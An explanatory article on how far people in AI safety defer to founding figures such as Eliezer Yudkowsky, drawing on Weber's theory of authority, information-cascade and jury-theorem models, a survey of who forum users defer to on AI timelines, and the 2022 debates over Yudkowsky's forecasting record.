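# Deference to founding figures in AI safety

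## The founding figures and what it means to defer to them

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Its largest claims concern systems far more capable than any that exist, and newcomers have few ways to check them. Most therefore rely to some extent on the judgement of people who have thought about the subject longest. Many have relied in particular on Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher. Since 2007, people in the field have publicly debated how much deference is wise, whose forecasts justify it, and what kind of authority the movement's founders hold.

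### The founders and their successors

In the post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) judges Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom to be the two people most responsible for developing and popularising the worry that AI could destroy humanity. Garfinkel nonetheless warns readers against trusting Yudkowsky's estimates too far.

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. He also founded the forum LessWrong, and the rationalist community formed around it and his essays on reasoning. In *DoomsdAI*, a New York Times profile that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted under that title, the reporter recalls Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him. A risk estimate like this, or "p(doom)" in the field's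 slang, is a stated probability that AI causes extinction or something comparable. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's research scientists likewise expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

Bostrom, then at Oxford, set out the worry in scholarly form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Maciej Cegłowski argued against the book in a talk also titled *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), describing it as a synthesis of the alarmist view that, given a few modest assumptions, explosive growth in machine intelligence is both dangerous and inevitable. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, places *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, in the same line of work.

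Four later figures matter because other people adopted their numerical estimates. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded much of the field. Paul Christiano led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, and has long disputed Yudkowsky's forecasts while sharing his concern. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote its 2020 report on timelines, or estimates of when AI will reach a very high level of capability. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, led the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of the coming years.

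Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and is now called Coefficient Giving. When it announced the new name on 18 November 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) claimed to have "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security from 2015 onwards, and said it had given more than $4 billion on behalf of Tuna and Moskovitz across all causes. The forecasts at issue date from before the name change and are usually attributed to Open Philanthropy.

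The organisation developed alongside effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. A large part of the argument about deference took place on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and much of the rest took place on LessWrong. The comments under a post are often as useful as the post itself.

### What it is to defer

To defer to someone is to adopt their belief, or move towards it, because they hold it and without judging the reasons oneself. *Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) distinguishes two motives, which can look the same to an observer. People may defer because they think the other person knows better, which lets them use knowledge they had no time to acquire. They may also defer because they are formally or socially expected to go along, which lets a group act together.

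An independent impression, often called an inside view, is what a person would believe from examining the arguments herself, before counting anyone else's opinion. It can include other people's reasons once she has understood and weighed them, but not the mere fact that they believe the conclusion. Her all-things-considered view is what she believes after also giving that fact some weight.

Suppose a student reads the main arguments about AI and arrives at a 5% chance of catastrophe. She then learns that a group of researchers she respects puts it, on average, at 30%. She trusts her own reading somewhat more, so she gives it a weight of 0.6 and theirs 0.4. A weighted average, the simplest way to combine the two estimates, gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30, or 15%. Her independent impression is still 5%, and her all-things-considered view is 15%. The 15% is the better basis for choosing a career. But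 the 5% is more useful to someone collecting opinions, because the 15% already includes the researchers' estimate, and anyone who also consults them would count it twice.

The vocabulary for discussing deference is older than most of the dispute, and Yudkowsky helped create it. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression* entry, Rolf Nelson complained in April 2008, on the group blog Overcoming Bias, that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before she factored in the opinions of others. Hal Finney invited suggestions, and Yudkowsky offered "independent impression". A year later Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed on LessWrong that people keep their impressions, drawn from evidence they had verified themselves, separate from their beliefs. The economist Robin Hanson liked the proposal but pointed out that indirection comes in degrees. If one person looked a fact up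 in an encyclopedia last week and another dimly remembers looking it up years ago, it is unclear which of them has an impression and which a belief. His point applies with some force to AI risk, where someone who works through every argument alone may still have got the list of arguments from Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

Philosophers have a parallel debate about epistemic authority, the standing of a person whose views on a subject deserve special weight. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, sorts the definitions by whether they depend on belief or on fact. On a belief-based account, a virologist is an authority for a layman if he believes that she is much better placed than he is to find the truth about viruses. On an objectivist account, she is an authority only if she is better placed, whatever he thinks. A combined account requires both. The gap must be substantial, and Jäger would not ordinarily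 call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Most published audits of AI forecasters are attempts to answer a separate question, which is how an outsider can tell who is better placed.

Deference also varies in strength. The strongest form is preemptionism, the doctrine that a layman should adopt the authority's view and let it replace all his own reasons on the matter. Jäger rejects it. The student above defers much less than this, since her own reading still counts for more than half. Even a very trusting patient keeps some judgement of his own, and he should stop treating his doctor as an authority if she prescribes 4,000 pills a day.

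Deferring is also different from being modest. A modest person averages the views of everyone competent, but as Issa Rice observed in *Epistemic deference*, a deferential person can pick a single thinker and follow him even when most others disagree. A reader who adopts Yudkowsky's 99.5% is highly deferential towards Yudkowsky and not at all modest towards the many researchers with lower figures.

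### Numbers, ideas and actions

People who say they defer to Yudkowsky may mean different things, as the comments on Garfinkel's post showed. Some adopt his estimate of how likely the worst outcome is. Others follow his judgment about which ideas deserve study, and may keep their own estimate. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo thought most of the benefit of deference came from this second kind, because there are so many possible ideas that newcomers need help choosing which to study. Garfinkel replied that whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative is a separate question from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight, and that he had been writing about the probabilities.

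Still others defer on what to do. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, used rough arithmetic to show how much a grantmaker's spending could change if they adopted someone else's estimate of AI risk without reflection. Work to prevent extinction by pandemic matters only if AI has not killed everyone first. Shah supposed that Yudkowsky put the chance of death by AI at about 99.99%. At that figure, the pandemic work matters in one future out of 10,000, so a funder should discount its value 10,000-fold. At Shah's own figure, which was below 50%, the discount is less than twofold.

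A person can show one of the three kinds of deference to a founder without showing the others. She might learn from Yudkowsky that alignment is a problem, take a risk estimate from Christiano, and spend her career on research that Yudkowsky considers useless. The question of how far she "defers to the founders" therefore has several answers.

### Weber on authority

The sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) asked why people obey, and his terms are useful for discussing deference to founders. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III* (1922), which comes from the posthumous *Economy and Society*, he defined authority as the likelihood that a given group will obey commands from a given source. Obeying means acting on a command because it is a command, whatever one thinks of its content. Those who obey must also regard the source as legitimate, and Weber distinguished three grounds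 on which they may do so.

Under legal-rational authority, people obey impersonal rules, and they obey an official only because those rules give him his office and only within its limits. Under traditional authority, they owe obedience personally to a chief whose position rests on long custom, which also binds him. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to an individual's exceptional sanctity, heroism or exemplary character, and to the order he proclaims. Weber did not expect to find these pure types unmixed in history. He offered them as tools for identifying which kinds of authority are present in a given case.

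Weber defines charisma as a quality for which others treat a person as having "supernatural, superhuman, or at least specifically exceptional powers or qualities". Only the followers' regard counts, whether or not the person really has such powers. (In Jäger's terms, Weber's account is belief-based.) His examples therefore include shamans, berserkers, Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, whom he suspected of being a sophisticated swindler, and the type of intellectual who gets carried away with his own success as a demagogue. Unlike an office-holder's staff, a charismatic leader's disciples have no salaries, careers or fixed duties, and they live largely on gifts. The leader characteristically sets aside precedent by saying, "It is written …, but I say unto you …"

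Such a leader must keep proving his gift through success. Originally the proof was a miracle. His followers recognize him freely because of this proof, but he regards recognition as their duty and those who withhold it as delinquent. If he goes too long without success, and above all if his leadership doesn't benefit his followers, he will probably lose his authority. Weber noted that floods and droughts could force a Chinese emperor to do public penance or even abdicate, because they showed that he lacked the virtue his office required.

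Pure charisma does not last, and later in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* Weber described its routinization, the conversion of a leader's personal authority into lasting offices, rules and traditions. Followers want their community to continue, and the leader's inner circle wants this even more, because its members would like a secure position and an ordinary family life. The problem usually becomes pressing when the leader disappears and someone must succeed him. A group may search for a new leader by fixed signs, as in the choice of a Dalai Lama, or consult an oracle. The leader may name an heir, or, if he doesn't, his closest followers may designate one for the community to accept. Another outcome is office charisma, where charisma passes from the person to the position. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* calls this perhaps the most important outcome for the study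 of religion.

Weber also held that influence from skill in discussion is not by itself authority, though a salon can come very close to the borderline. This distinction matters in AI safety, a field made up largely of people who write essays for one another. Showing that many people find Yudkowsky convincing is therefore not enough to show that he holds authority in Weber's sense.

### Two readings of the debates

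On one reading, the founders of AI safety earned their authority by giving reasons, and people give their views more or less weight depending on how good those reasons are and how accurate their forecasts prove. Yudkowsky's conduct lends this reading some support. Garfinkel, while criticising him, acknowledged that Yudkowsky does not ask for deference, has often warned against too much of it, and has spent a huge amount of time explaining his views so that others can evaluate them.

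The other reading is that people gathered around a few charismatic founders they thought exceptional, and the movement is now managing what it inherited from them. On this reading, the audits of forecasts, the rules about reporting one's independent impression and the professional grantmaking are ways of making that inheritance routine. This reading has some support too. The company Mechanize, answering critics who say that its work will destroy the world, complained in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single unifying text, but does have a central figure in Yudkowsky. Garfinkel had even encountered the idea that Yudkowsky is virtually the only person able to think clearly about alignment. The fit with Weber is imperfect, though, because Yudkowsky is still writing and the succession crisis that usually exposes routinization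 has not happened.

People in the field check their leaders' predictions in detail and in public, but that doesn't show whether the leaders' authority rests on argument or on charisma. In Weber's account, a charismatic leader's followers also watch whether he delivers, and leave him when he fails for long enough. A founder could therefore lose standing after a run of bad forecasts under either kind of authority. Any difference must lie in how the checking works. If authority rests on argument, a failed forecast about nanotechnology should lower trust roughly as far as it bears on the question at hand, and someone who has weighed the case and rejects it is at worst mistaken. If it rests on charisma, failure counts against the leader's gift itself, and anyone who withholds recognition has done something wrong.

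The main exchanges span nearly twenty years. Yudkowsky published early essays on argument and authority in 2007 and debated Hanson in 2008. Gregory Lewis defended epistemic modesty in October 2017, Cotra's report followed in 2020, and Yudkowsky's published debates with Ngo and Christiano began in late 2021. Activity peaked in 2022, with Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" in April, Cotton-Barratt's post in May, and Garfinkel's post and Christiano's list of agreements and disagreements in June. Further critiques of Yudkowsky followed in April and August 2023. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out that September (MIRI, *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!*, 2025). Astral Codex Ten blog posts that discuss Cotra run from February 2022 to February 2026, according to the index page *Ajeya Cotra*. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026)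 looked back on the book's first year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* on 16 September 2026.

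## Who defers to whom, and how deference distorts group opinion

### A survey of deference on timelines

In October 2022 Sam Clarke complained on the EA Forum, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, that people asked about timelines readily gave a median year but seldom explained how they had arrived at it. Clarke suspected that few had worked it out for themselves, and that all they knew about the subject traced back to the same ten or so people. At Kokotajlo's suggestion, Clarke attached a survey to the post to find out who people deferred to. It was open to anyone, and 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong responded.

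In *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023), respondents named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. The most common answers were Cotra and the respondents themselves, meaning their own independent impressions. Each came up at least twice as often as any answer below them. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone lower down. When Clarke weighted the answers, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed a little, but the same names stayed on top.

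On timelines, Yudkowsky was one authority among several, and Cotra ranked well ahead of him. The survey didn't cover risk estimates or whose research ideas people followed, and he could have ranked quite differently on those.

Clarke thought that some of the five people at the top relied on similar assumptions or arguments, and so regrouped the answers. Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the method of Cotra's 2020 report in an Open Philanthropy cluster, put Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and kept Kokotajlo separate. A respondent who listed Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano was perhaps drawing on closer to one and a half separate opinions than three.

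Clarke had also expected respondents to give more weight to Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, and to surveys of AI experts. Clarke was glad they hadn't, partly because many of the surveyed experts gave inconsistent answers and forecasting is not their job. These respondents mostly preferred named individuals to pooled opinion, but a commenter pointed out that the research group Epoch, in its own weighting, had relied more on Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety, and less on Cotra.

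The respondents were self-selected, so they may not resemble forum users in general, let alone the people who make decisions about AI. They ranked their authorities without saying how much weight they gave each one. It is also unclear how closely someone must examine an argument before their conclusion counts as an independent impression rather than deference. One commenter on Clarke's original post had read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015 and found that his model of unfriendly AI made sense, but had "mostly" deferred to him after noticing how much smarter he was on these things, and so could honestly have reported either deference or an independent impression.

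Clarke was surprised by how many people claimed a view of their own, and wondered whether they did so because it is "cool to say you have inside views". Another commenter thought people would feel this pull even when answering anonymously, since they may not like to admit even to themselves that they have no such view, and suggested reading the results as a list of those whom people *claim* to defer to. One respondent later admitted to perhaps having claimed an inside view when they really had some confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Clarke also suspected that some of the less-cited authorities were themselves deferring to the most-cited ones. All these errors understate deference, so the true amount was probably higher than the answers suggest.

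### Counting one opinion several times

Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She then hears three people say 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If each of them also started at 10%, each must have found evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 9. If they found it separately, she should multiply her own odds by 9 three times, which takes her to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. Her estimate should be far higher than theirs because each of them has seen only a third of the evidence. But if all three copied their figure from one source, there is only one body of evidence, so she should multiply by 9 once and arrive at 50%.

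In most real cases, speakers share some of their evidence but not all of it. For example, all three speakers might read the same report, which multiplies their odds by 3, and then each find separate evidence that multiplies them by 3 again. The reader should count the report once and each separate finding once. Her odds then rise by a factor of 81, to 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%.

The harm from double counting depends on how people combine opinions. A reader who averages her 10% with three reports of 50% gets 40%, but she would get 30% if she treated the three reports as one. A commenter on Clarke's post recommended a different rule, drawn from formal work on the subject, in which she multiplies her odds by the other person's odds. Under that rule, someone who says 50% contributes a factor of 1 and doesn't change her estimate, however many times she hears it, because the rule in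 effect assumes that he started from 50%. So to learn anything from another person's probability, she needs some idea of what he believed before he looked into the matter, which people rarely mention.

Double counting can make people overconfident even when it doesn't change their estimates. Someone who already says "2040" and hears the same date from ten acquaintances will keep her estimate but hold it more firmly than she should. Clarke worried that this would lead the community to think it had more or less worked the question out.

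A commenter on the same post remembered a chain of this kind from 2018. More than a dozen people had said that AI was about to reach some threshold of capability (the commenter has since forgotten which). When asked why, they said that a lot of smart people they trusted were saying it. The commenter found a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. AI did reach the threshold about a year later, so Hassabis was right, and so was anyone who believed the dozen, but their agreement had added little or no evidence beyond his claim.

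Asking for reasons only partly solves the problem. Another commenter warned that a listener who hears "AI is N years away because of X, Y and Z" may think she is responding to X, Y and Z when she is using them as an excuse to believe the speaker. A speaker who knows the counterarguments also may not mention them. A third commenter described an error groups make about outsiders, "anti-deference", in which people treat the pessimism of a critic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts that deep learning can lead to human-level AI, as a reason to expect such AI even sooner.

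### Cascades

Careful people could in principle avoid the mistake of double counting. But in 1992, economists working independently of one another showed that a group can go badly wrong even if nobody in it makes a mistake.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. The one person with a tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second person has a tip for B but infers that the first had a tip for A. The two tips cancel, so she relies on the 51% chance and also chooses A. She would have done so whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. All 100 end up at A, though their tips taken together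 make it practically certain that B is better.

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often this should happen. In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt a practice, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private signal that is right with probability *p*, sees earlier people's choices but not their signals, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

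Take *p* to be 60%. The first person follows her signal. The second follows his if it agrees with her choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both adopt, the third person should adopt too, even if her own signal is against it. The chance that the first two both adopt is 48% if the practice is good and 28% if it is bad, so their choices favour its being good by about 1.7 to 1, while her signal counts against it by only 1.5 to 1. Everyone after her is in the same position and adopts regardless of their own signal, which is an information cascade. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The chance of getting through ten people without a cascade is below 0.1%.

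In the long run, the group settles on the right choice with probability *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. If signals are right 60% of the time, this is 63%, barely better than the first person would do alone, however many people follow her. If signals are right 75% of the time, the group still settles on the wrong choice almost one time in five.

In a later survey of this research, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) mention patients who turned down good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. They also show that if everyone could see the earlier signals, evidence would keep accumulating and the group would eventually get the answer right, but when people see only the choices, evidence stops accumulating after the first few. A forum where people write out their arguments at length resembles the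 first case, and a party where they exchange median forecast years resembles the second.

The cascade model fits some kinds of deference better than others because it requires coarse choices, such as adopt or reject. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledged in 1992 that a group whose members can choose from a continuous range will generally converge on the right answer. Probabilities form such a range. Someone who lowers her risk estimate from 30% to 28% reveals that she has learned something, even though she still broadly agrees with everyone else. Cascades should therefore be more common in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to change careers or fund a project. One LessWrong writer reported that every funder they had asked about human intelligence enhancement, more than five, had dismissed it because timelines were short. That could be a cascade, or each funder could have thought through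 timelines independently. Earlier in the same discussion, another user had argued that people usually check the arguments they repeat.

The theory's most uncomfortable implication for a field with founders is that a leader can leave her followers worse off by being slightly better informed than they are. If the best-informed person goes first, everyone else copies her, even when her advantage is tiny. Suppose she is right 61% of the time and all the others 60%. The second person should follow her even when his own evidence disagrees, and so should everyone after him, so only her evidence is ever used and the whole group is right 61% of the time. If she were right only 59% of the time, the second person would trust his own evidence, and everyone after him would have more evidence to use.

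Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in a cascade knows that the agreement rests on one or two people's information, so it can be broken by a modest piece of public news or one well-informed latecomer who trusts her own judgement. Double counting makes opinions hard to change, because people think they have far more evidence than they do. If a founder's followers left after a single clear failure, that would look more like a cascade. Double counting would better explain why they stayed after several, though personal devotion would explain it too.

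### When copying beats voting

The classic argument for making up one's own mind is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If the members of a group are equally able, are each more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and err independently, the majority will be right more often than any single member. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty.

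If nine judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time. With 99 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all nine judges instead follow one member of the group, the group is right only 60% of the time. If three of the nine vote as a bloc, accuracy falls to about 67%. A bloc of five decides every case, which brings accuracy back to 60%.

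But suppose that one judge is right 75% of the time. A group that copies her does better than nine ordinary judges voting independently, though eleven would edge just ahead of her. If Clarke was right that opinion on timelines comes from about ten people, a single forecaster who was that much better than the rest would be about as good a guide as a vote among them. (The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones.)

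It can be difficult to identify the better judge. If a group means to copy the judge who is right 75% of the time but picks an ordinary one by mistake, it will be right only 60% of the time. To do better on average than by voting, the group must be about 89% sure that it has picked the right person. Giving the better judge extra votes works better than either copying her or giving everyone an equal vote. If she has three votes, and the other eight judges keep one each and still think for themselves, the majority is right about 79% of the time. Some deference to an able founder therefore improves a group's opinion, provided that the others don't defer to her before they vote.

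Both of Condorcet's conditions are doubtful for AI risk. People who have never deferred to anyone may still make the same errors because they read the same essays. And no one can show that the typical judge does better than a coin toss on an event without precedent. If nine independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 27% of the time, and a larger group does worse.

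### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. MIRI had failed to solve it, and Christiano's schemes had no chance of working in practice. Chris Olah's research on reading the internal workings of AI systems might at best produce a warning that the managers of an AI project would ignore. He concluded that, since survival was out of reach, people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

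Yudkowsky defined dignity as a gain in the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore adds about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%. This definition gives people a reason to keep working when nothing they do seems likely to matter. He also told readers not to lie, panic or abandon their ethics for the sake of some desperate scheme.

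The post's April Fool's Day date confused people. At the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is all a joke, and Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!" A later comment, which he and Soares endorsed, explained that only the title and this last exchange were jokes. In the same exchange, the questioner wants somebody to tell him which world to believe in. Yudkowsky, who has already advised him to work out what is true, adds drily that many effective altruists disapprove of taking one person's word without mixing in other people's opinions. When the questioner asks whether he should give Yudkowsky's view at least a small probability, Yudkowsky says he would rather the questioner didn't do so only out of obligation.

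The post drew more than 500 comments. One reader said it had brought them to tears. Another said it had helped convince them to try to solve alignment themselves, and a third felt they were going crazy when they saw how many people had voted for it. Much of the argument was about attitude. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on Jeffrey Ladish's website, accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. It objects that the proposed mindset is depressing and would make it harder to maximise those odds.

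Garfinkel saw the episode as evidence of deference, and wrote most of *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* in response to it. In reflections he added after the discussion, he wrote that the April post contained no substantial new arguments and that he couldn't imagine a similar post by anybody else having nearly as large an effect. He concluded that Yudkowsky's beliefs move people beyond the effect of his arguments. The timing gives this some support. Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which sets out his reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone, only in June, and he opened it by admitting that he had failed several times to write a well-organised list of them.

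A more charitable explanation, which comes mostly from Garfinkel himself, is that people may have had good reason to defer to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel thinks that Yudkowsky has probably spent more time on AI risk than anyone else, and that when a respected person has studied a question for years and believes the danger is very high, others should take that into account. One commenter on the April post gave Yudkowsky's years of work as the reason for paying him much more attention than a stranger. Yudkowsky's announcement also contained new information. He recalled once thinking survival about as likely as not, and he reported, as MIRI's founder, that its efforts had failed. Readers without access to MIRI's work could reasonably treat his change of mind as evidence of what he had seen there.

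It is harder to say how far they should have moved. The announcement was partly old news, since Yudkowsky had called the situation incredibly grim in a widely read discussion the previous November. Long study is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who study a danger for years tend to have found it alarming to begin with. For that reason, Garfinkel suspected that even the average risk estimate among people who had studied AI risk might be too high. A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, who had a very high opinion of his thinking, cautioned that founders get things wrong more easily in a young and messy field than in a normal science, and added that most people working full-time on alignment gave far lower risk estimates than Yudkowsky did.

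Garfinkel's evidence shows that Yudkowsky's name made a difference, but not that readers deferred to his risk estimate. Garfinkel gave no figures for what readers believed before and after, and many of those who were upset may already have shared the estimate and objected to the advice. A reader who raised her risk estimate because a well-informed man had raised his was responding to evidence, but if she raised it again on seeing how frightened everyone else was, she was counting his opinion twice. Garfinkel worried most about newcomers, who are quick to defer to well-known figures and may not know how widely opinion in the field varies.

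## The 2022 audit of Yudkowsky's predictions

Whether newcomers should trust Yudkowsky depends partly on how his earlier forecasts turned out. Two people publicly addressed this in the spring of 2022, a month apart. One complained that Yudkowsky had no record anyone could score, while the other reviewed his old writing and judged some of it anyway.

### A record that nobody can score

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (20 May 2022), Jotto999, a LessWrong user who also forecasts on Metaculus, accused Yudkowsky of taking credit as a forecaster without doing the work. Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who keeps predicting trouble in the markets without saying when, then reminds everyone of the warning each time prices fall. Jotto999 argued that to deserve prestige as a forecaster, a person should record forecasts in advance, word them so that people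 will agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck.

Two of Yudkowsky's remarks on Twitter provoked the complaint. In the spring of 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for when a weak form of general AI will arrive moved about five years closer, then about another five a month later. The second move followed DeepMind's announcement of Gato, a single system that could both handle language and play games. Yudkowsky wrote that a slightly better reasoner spends life watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", having got there six years before them. After the second move he added that he hadn't updated at all. He had published no forecast of his own for that date, so nobody could compare his view with the median.

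Yudkowsky had explained elsewhere that he withheld dates because he considered naming years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", feared that his stated probabilities would be stupider than his intuitions, and worried about other people's mental health. He said only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* rejects these reasons. It argues that withholding dates does little for people's mental health when Yudkowsky has told them for years that they are doomed, and it cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that people get better at stating probabilities with practice. Jotto999 also disputed the view that short-range questions cannot test long-range judgement. Perhaps nobody can forecast AI thirty years ahead, but if some people can, they are probably among those who forecast well three years ahead.

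Kokotajlo objected to the post's statement that Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great forecasting record. The quotations didn't show that, so Jotto999 crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied". Kokotajlo also thought Yudkowsky was right about Gato, which only combined components that researchers had already published. David Johnston said he had moved his own forecast from 2034 to 2026 on the news because he had doubted that anyone would bother to combine those particular skills in one system. Kokotajlo said that he, too, would trust his own AI forecasts over the typical Metaculus forecast, but that neither he nor Yudkowsky had much of a record, and that outsiders could reasonably defer to Metaculus over both of them.

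Yudkowsky replied that he had made a prediction. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would be in three years, which implied that it would move again within that time, and it moved within one month. He called this "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one". Eli Tyre, another LessWrong user, answered that this was the problem with implied predictions. If the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking, or, more likely, everyone would have forgotten the tweet.

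A user called artifex pointed out that the prediction was also too easy, because a median that responds to news will move a lot in both directions. Suppose it follows an unbiased random walk with a standard deviation of ten years over a three-year period. It then has about a 62% chance of being at least five years below its starting point at some point in that period, and the same chance of being at least five years above. In the thread under Jotto999's post, artifex gave an 80% chance that the median on Metaculus's general AI question would shorten by five years within three years, and later reported that it had both shortened and lengthened. The median was June 2036 in July 2022, July 2043 two months later, and March 2038 some time after that. Yudkowsky's more interesting claim was that the forecasters' errors were predictably in one direction, and a seven-year move the other way within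 two months counts against it.

Commenters also disagreed about how much Yudkowsky had claimed. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of his at MIRI, thought he had said only that one Metaculus estimate was wrong, which takes no special ability to predict the future. Christiano disagreed, saying that Yudkowsky had claimed many times to predict things better than other people and had offered this as a reason to dismiss their arguments. Zack Davis, who admired Yudkowsky's early essays, thought the "hyper-arrogant act" intimidated many students into deferring to Yudkowsky even when he was plainly wrong. Davis thought people with standing in the community should challenge it.

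Commenters found some evidence of Yudkowsky's track record. He bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the stock market reached its low for the year. A public register of bets lists two that he lost and none that he won, though in one of them he had staked 1 against 20 and would have expected to lose. He also had open bets with Christiano and with the economist Bryan Caplan. One user remembered hearing him say at a party in March 2005 that a program able to beat Go champions would be a sign of real progress. Such a program came eleven years later, and it arguably was such a sign. Metaculus's page for his public predictions listed none that had resolved. These cases were too few to show whether events he gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time.

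The same holds for nearly everyone else in the field. A later reviewer of the post agreed with its main point but thought it focused far too much on Yudkowsky, since relatively few people in the community have a significant forecasting record. In comments that Bensinger relayed to the thread, Elizabeth van Nostrand said that the most important problems often don't suit precise forecasts, and that someone can have valuable models of the world without being good at forecasting. She also granted that precise forecasts are much harder to fake. An outsider deciding how far to trust Yudkowsky must therefore rely mostly on what he has said in prose.

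### Garfinkel's examples

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published on 19 June 2022, Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave six examples of judgements by Yudkowsky that he considered dramatic and overconfident. One was Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate with Hanson about takeoff. Garfinkel regarded two of the examples as clear failures and three as open to dispute. The sixth concerned Yudkowsky's attitude to the other five.

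The oldest prediction is about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom. In an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010", but it did not. He thought it virtually certain that someone would deliberately misuse the technology, and that the only stable outcomes were for civilisation to create superintelligence or wipe itself out. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute that became MIRI. The institute's original purpose was to build an AI quickly, in the belief that only a superintelligence could manage the danger.

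The longest critical comment under the post compared citing Yudkowsky's early predictions to digging up somebody's high-school essays. The commenter had believed at school that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within the year. Yudkowsky had also disowned his early work. His website asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'".

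Garfinkel replied that he had mentioned Yudkowsky's age twice, and that twenty is not that young. A schoolboy's opinion of nuclear power usually comes from other people, whereas Yudkowsky had reached an unusual conclusion after long thought, then founded an organisation and planned his working life around it. The conclusion was also strikingly like his present one, that a new technology will soon kill everyone. Garfinkel's argument is the stronger one, though the date is weaker evidence than he suggests. In the same passage, Yudkowsky reported that Eric Drexler, the engineer who had done most to popularise nanotechnology, was giving a rough estimate of 2013. Since the best-known expert shared the error, it is weak evidence about Yudkowsky in particular, and his near-certainty of catastrophe is stronger evidence.

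In 2001, the best guess of Yudkowsky's institute was that its own AI would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute produced no such AI. The critic in the comments pointed out that Garfinkel had not quoted the words that follow, which call this "only a guess" and heavily dependent on funding. To the critic, it sounded like a range that Yudkowsky held with about 70% confidence, and even a well-calibrated forecaster would miss such ranges about three times in ten.

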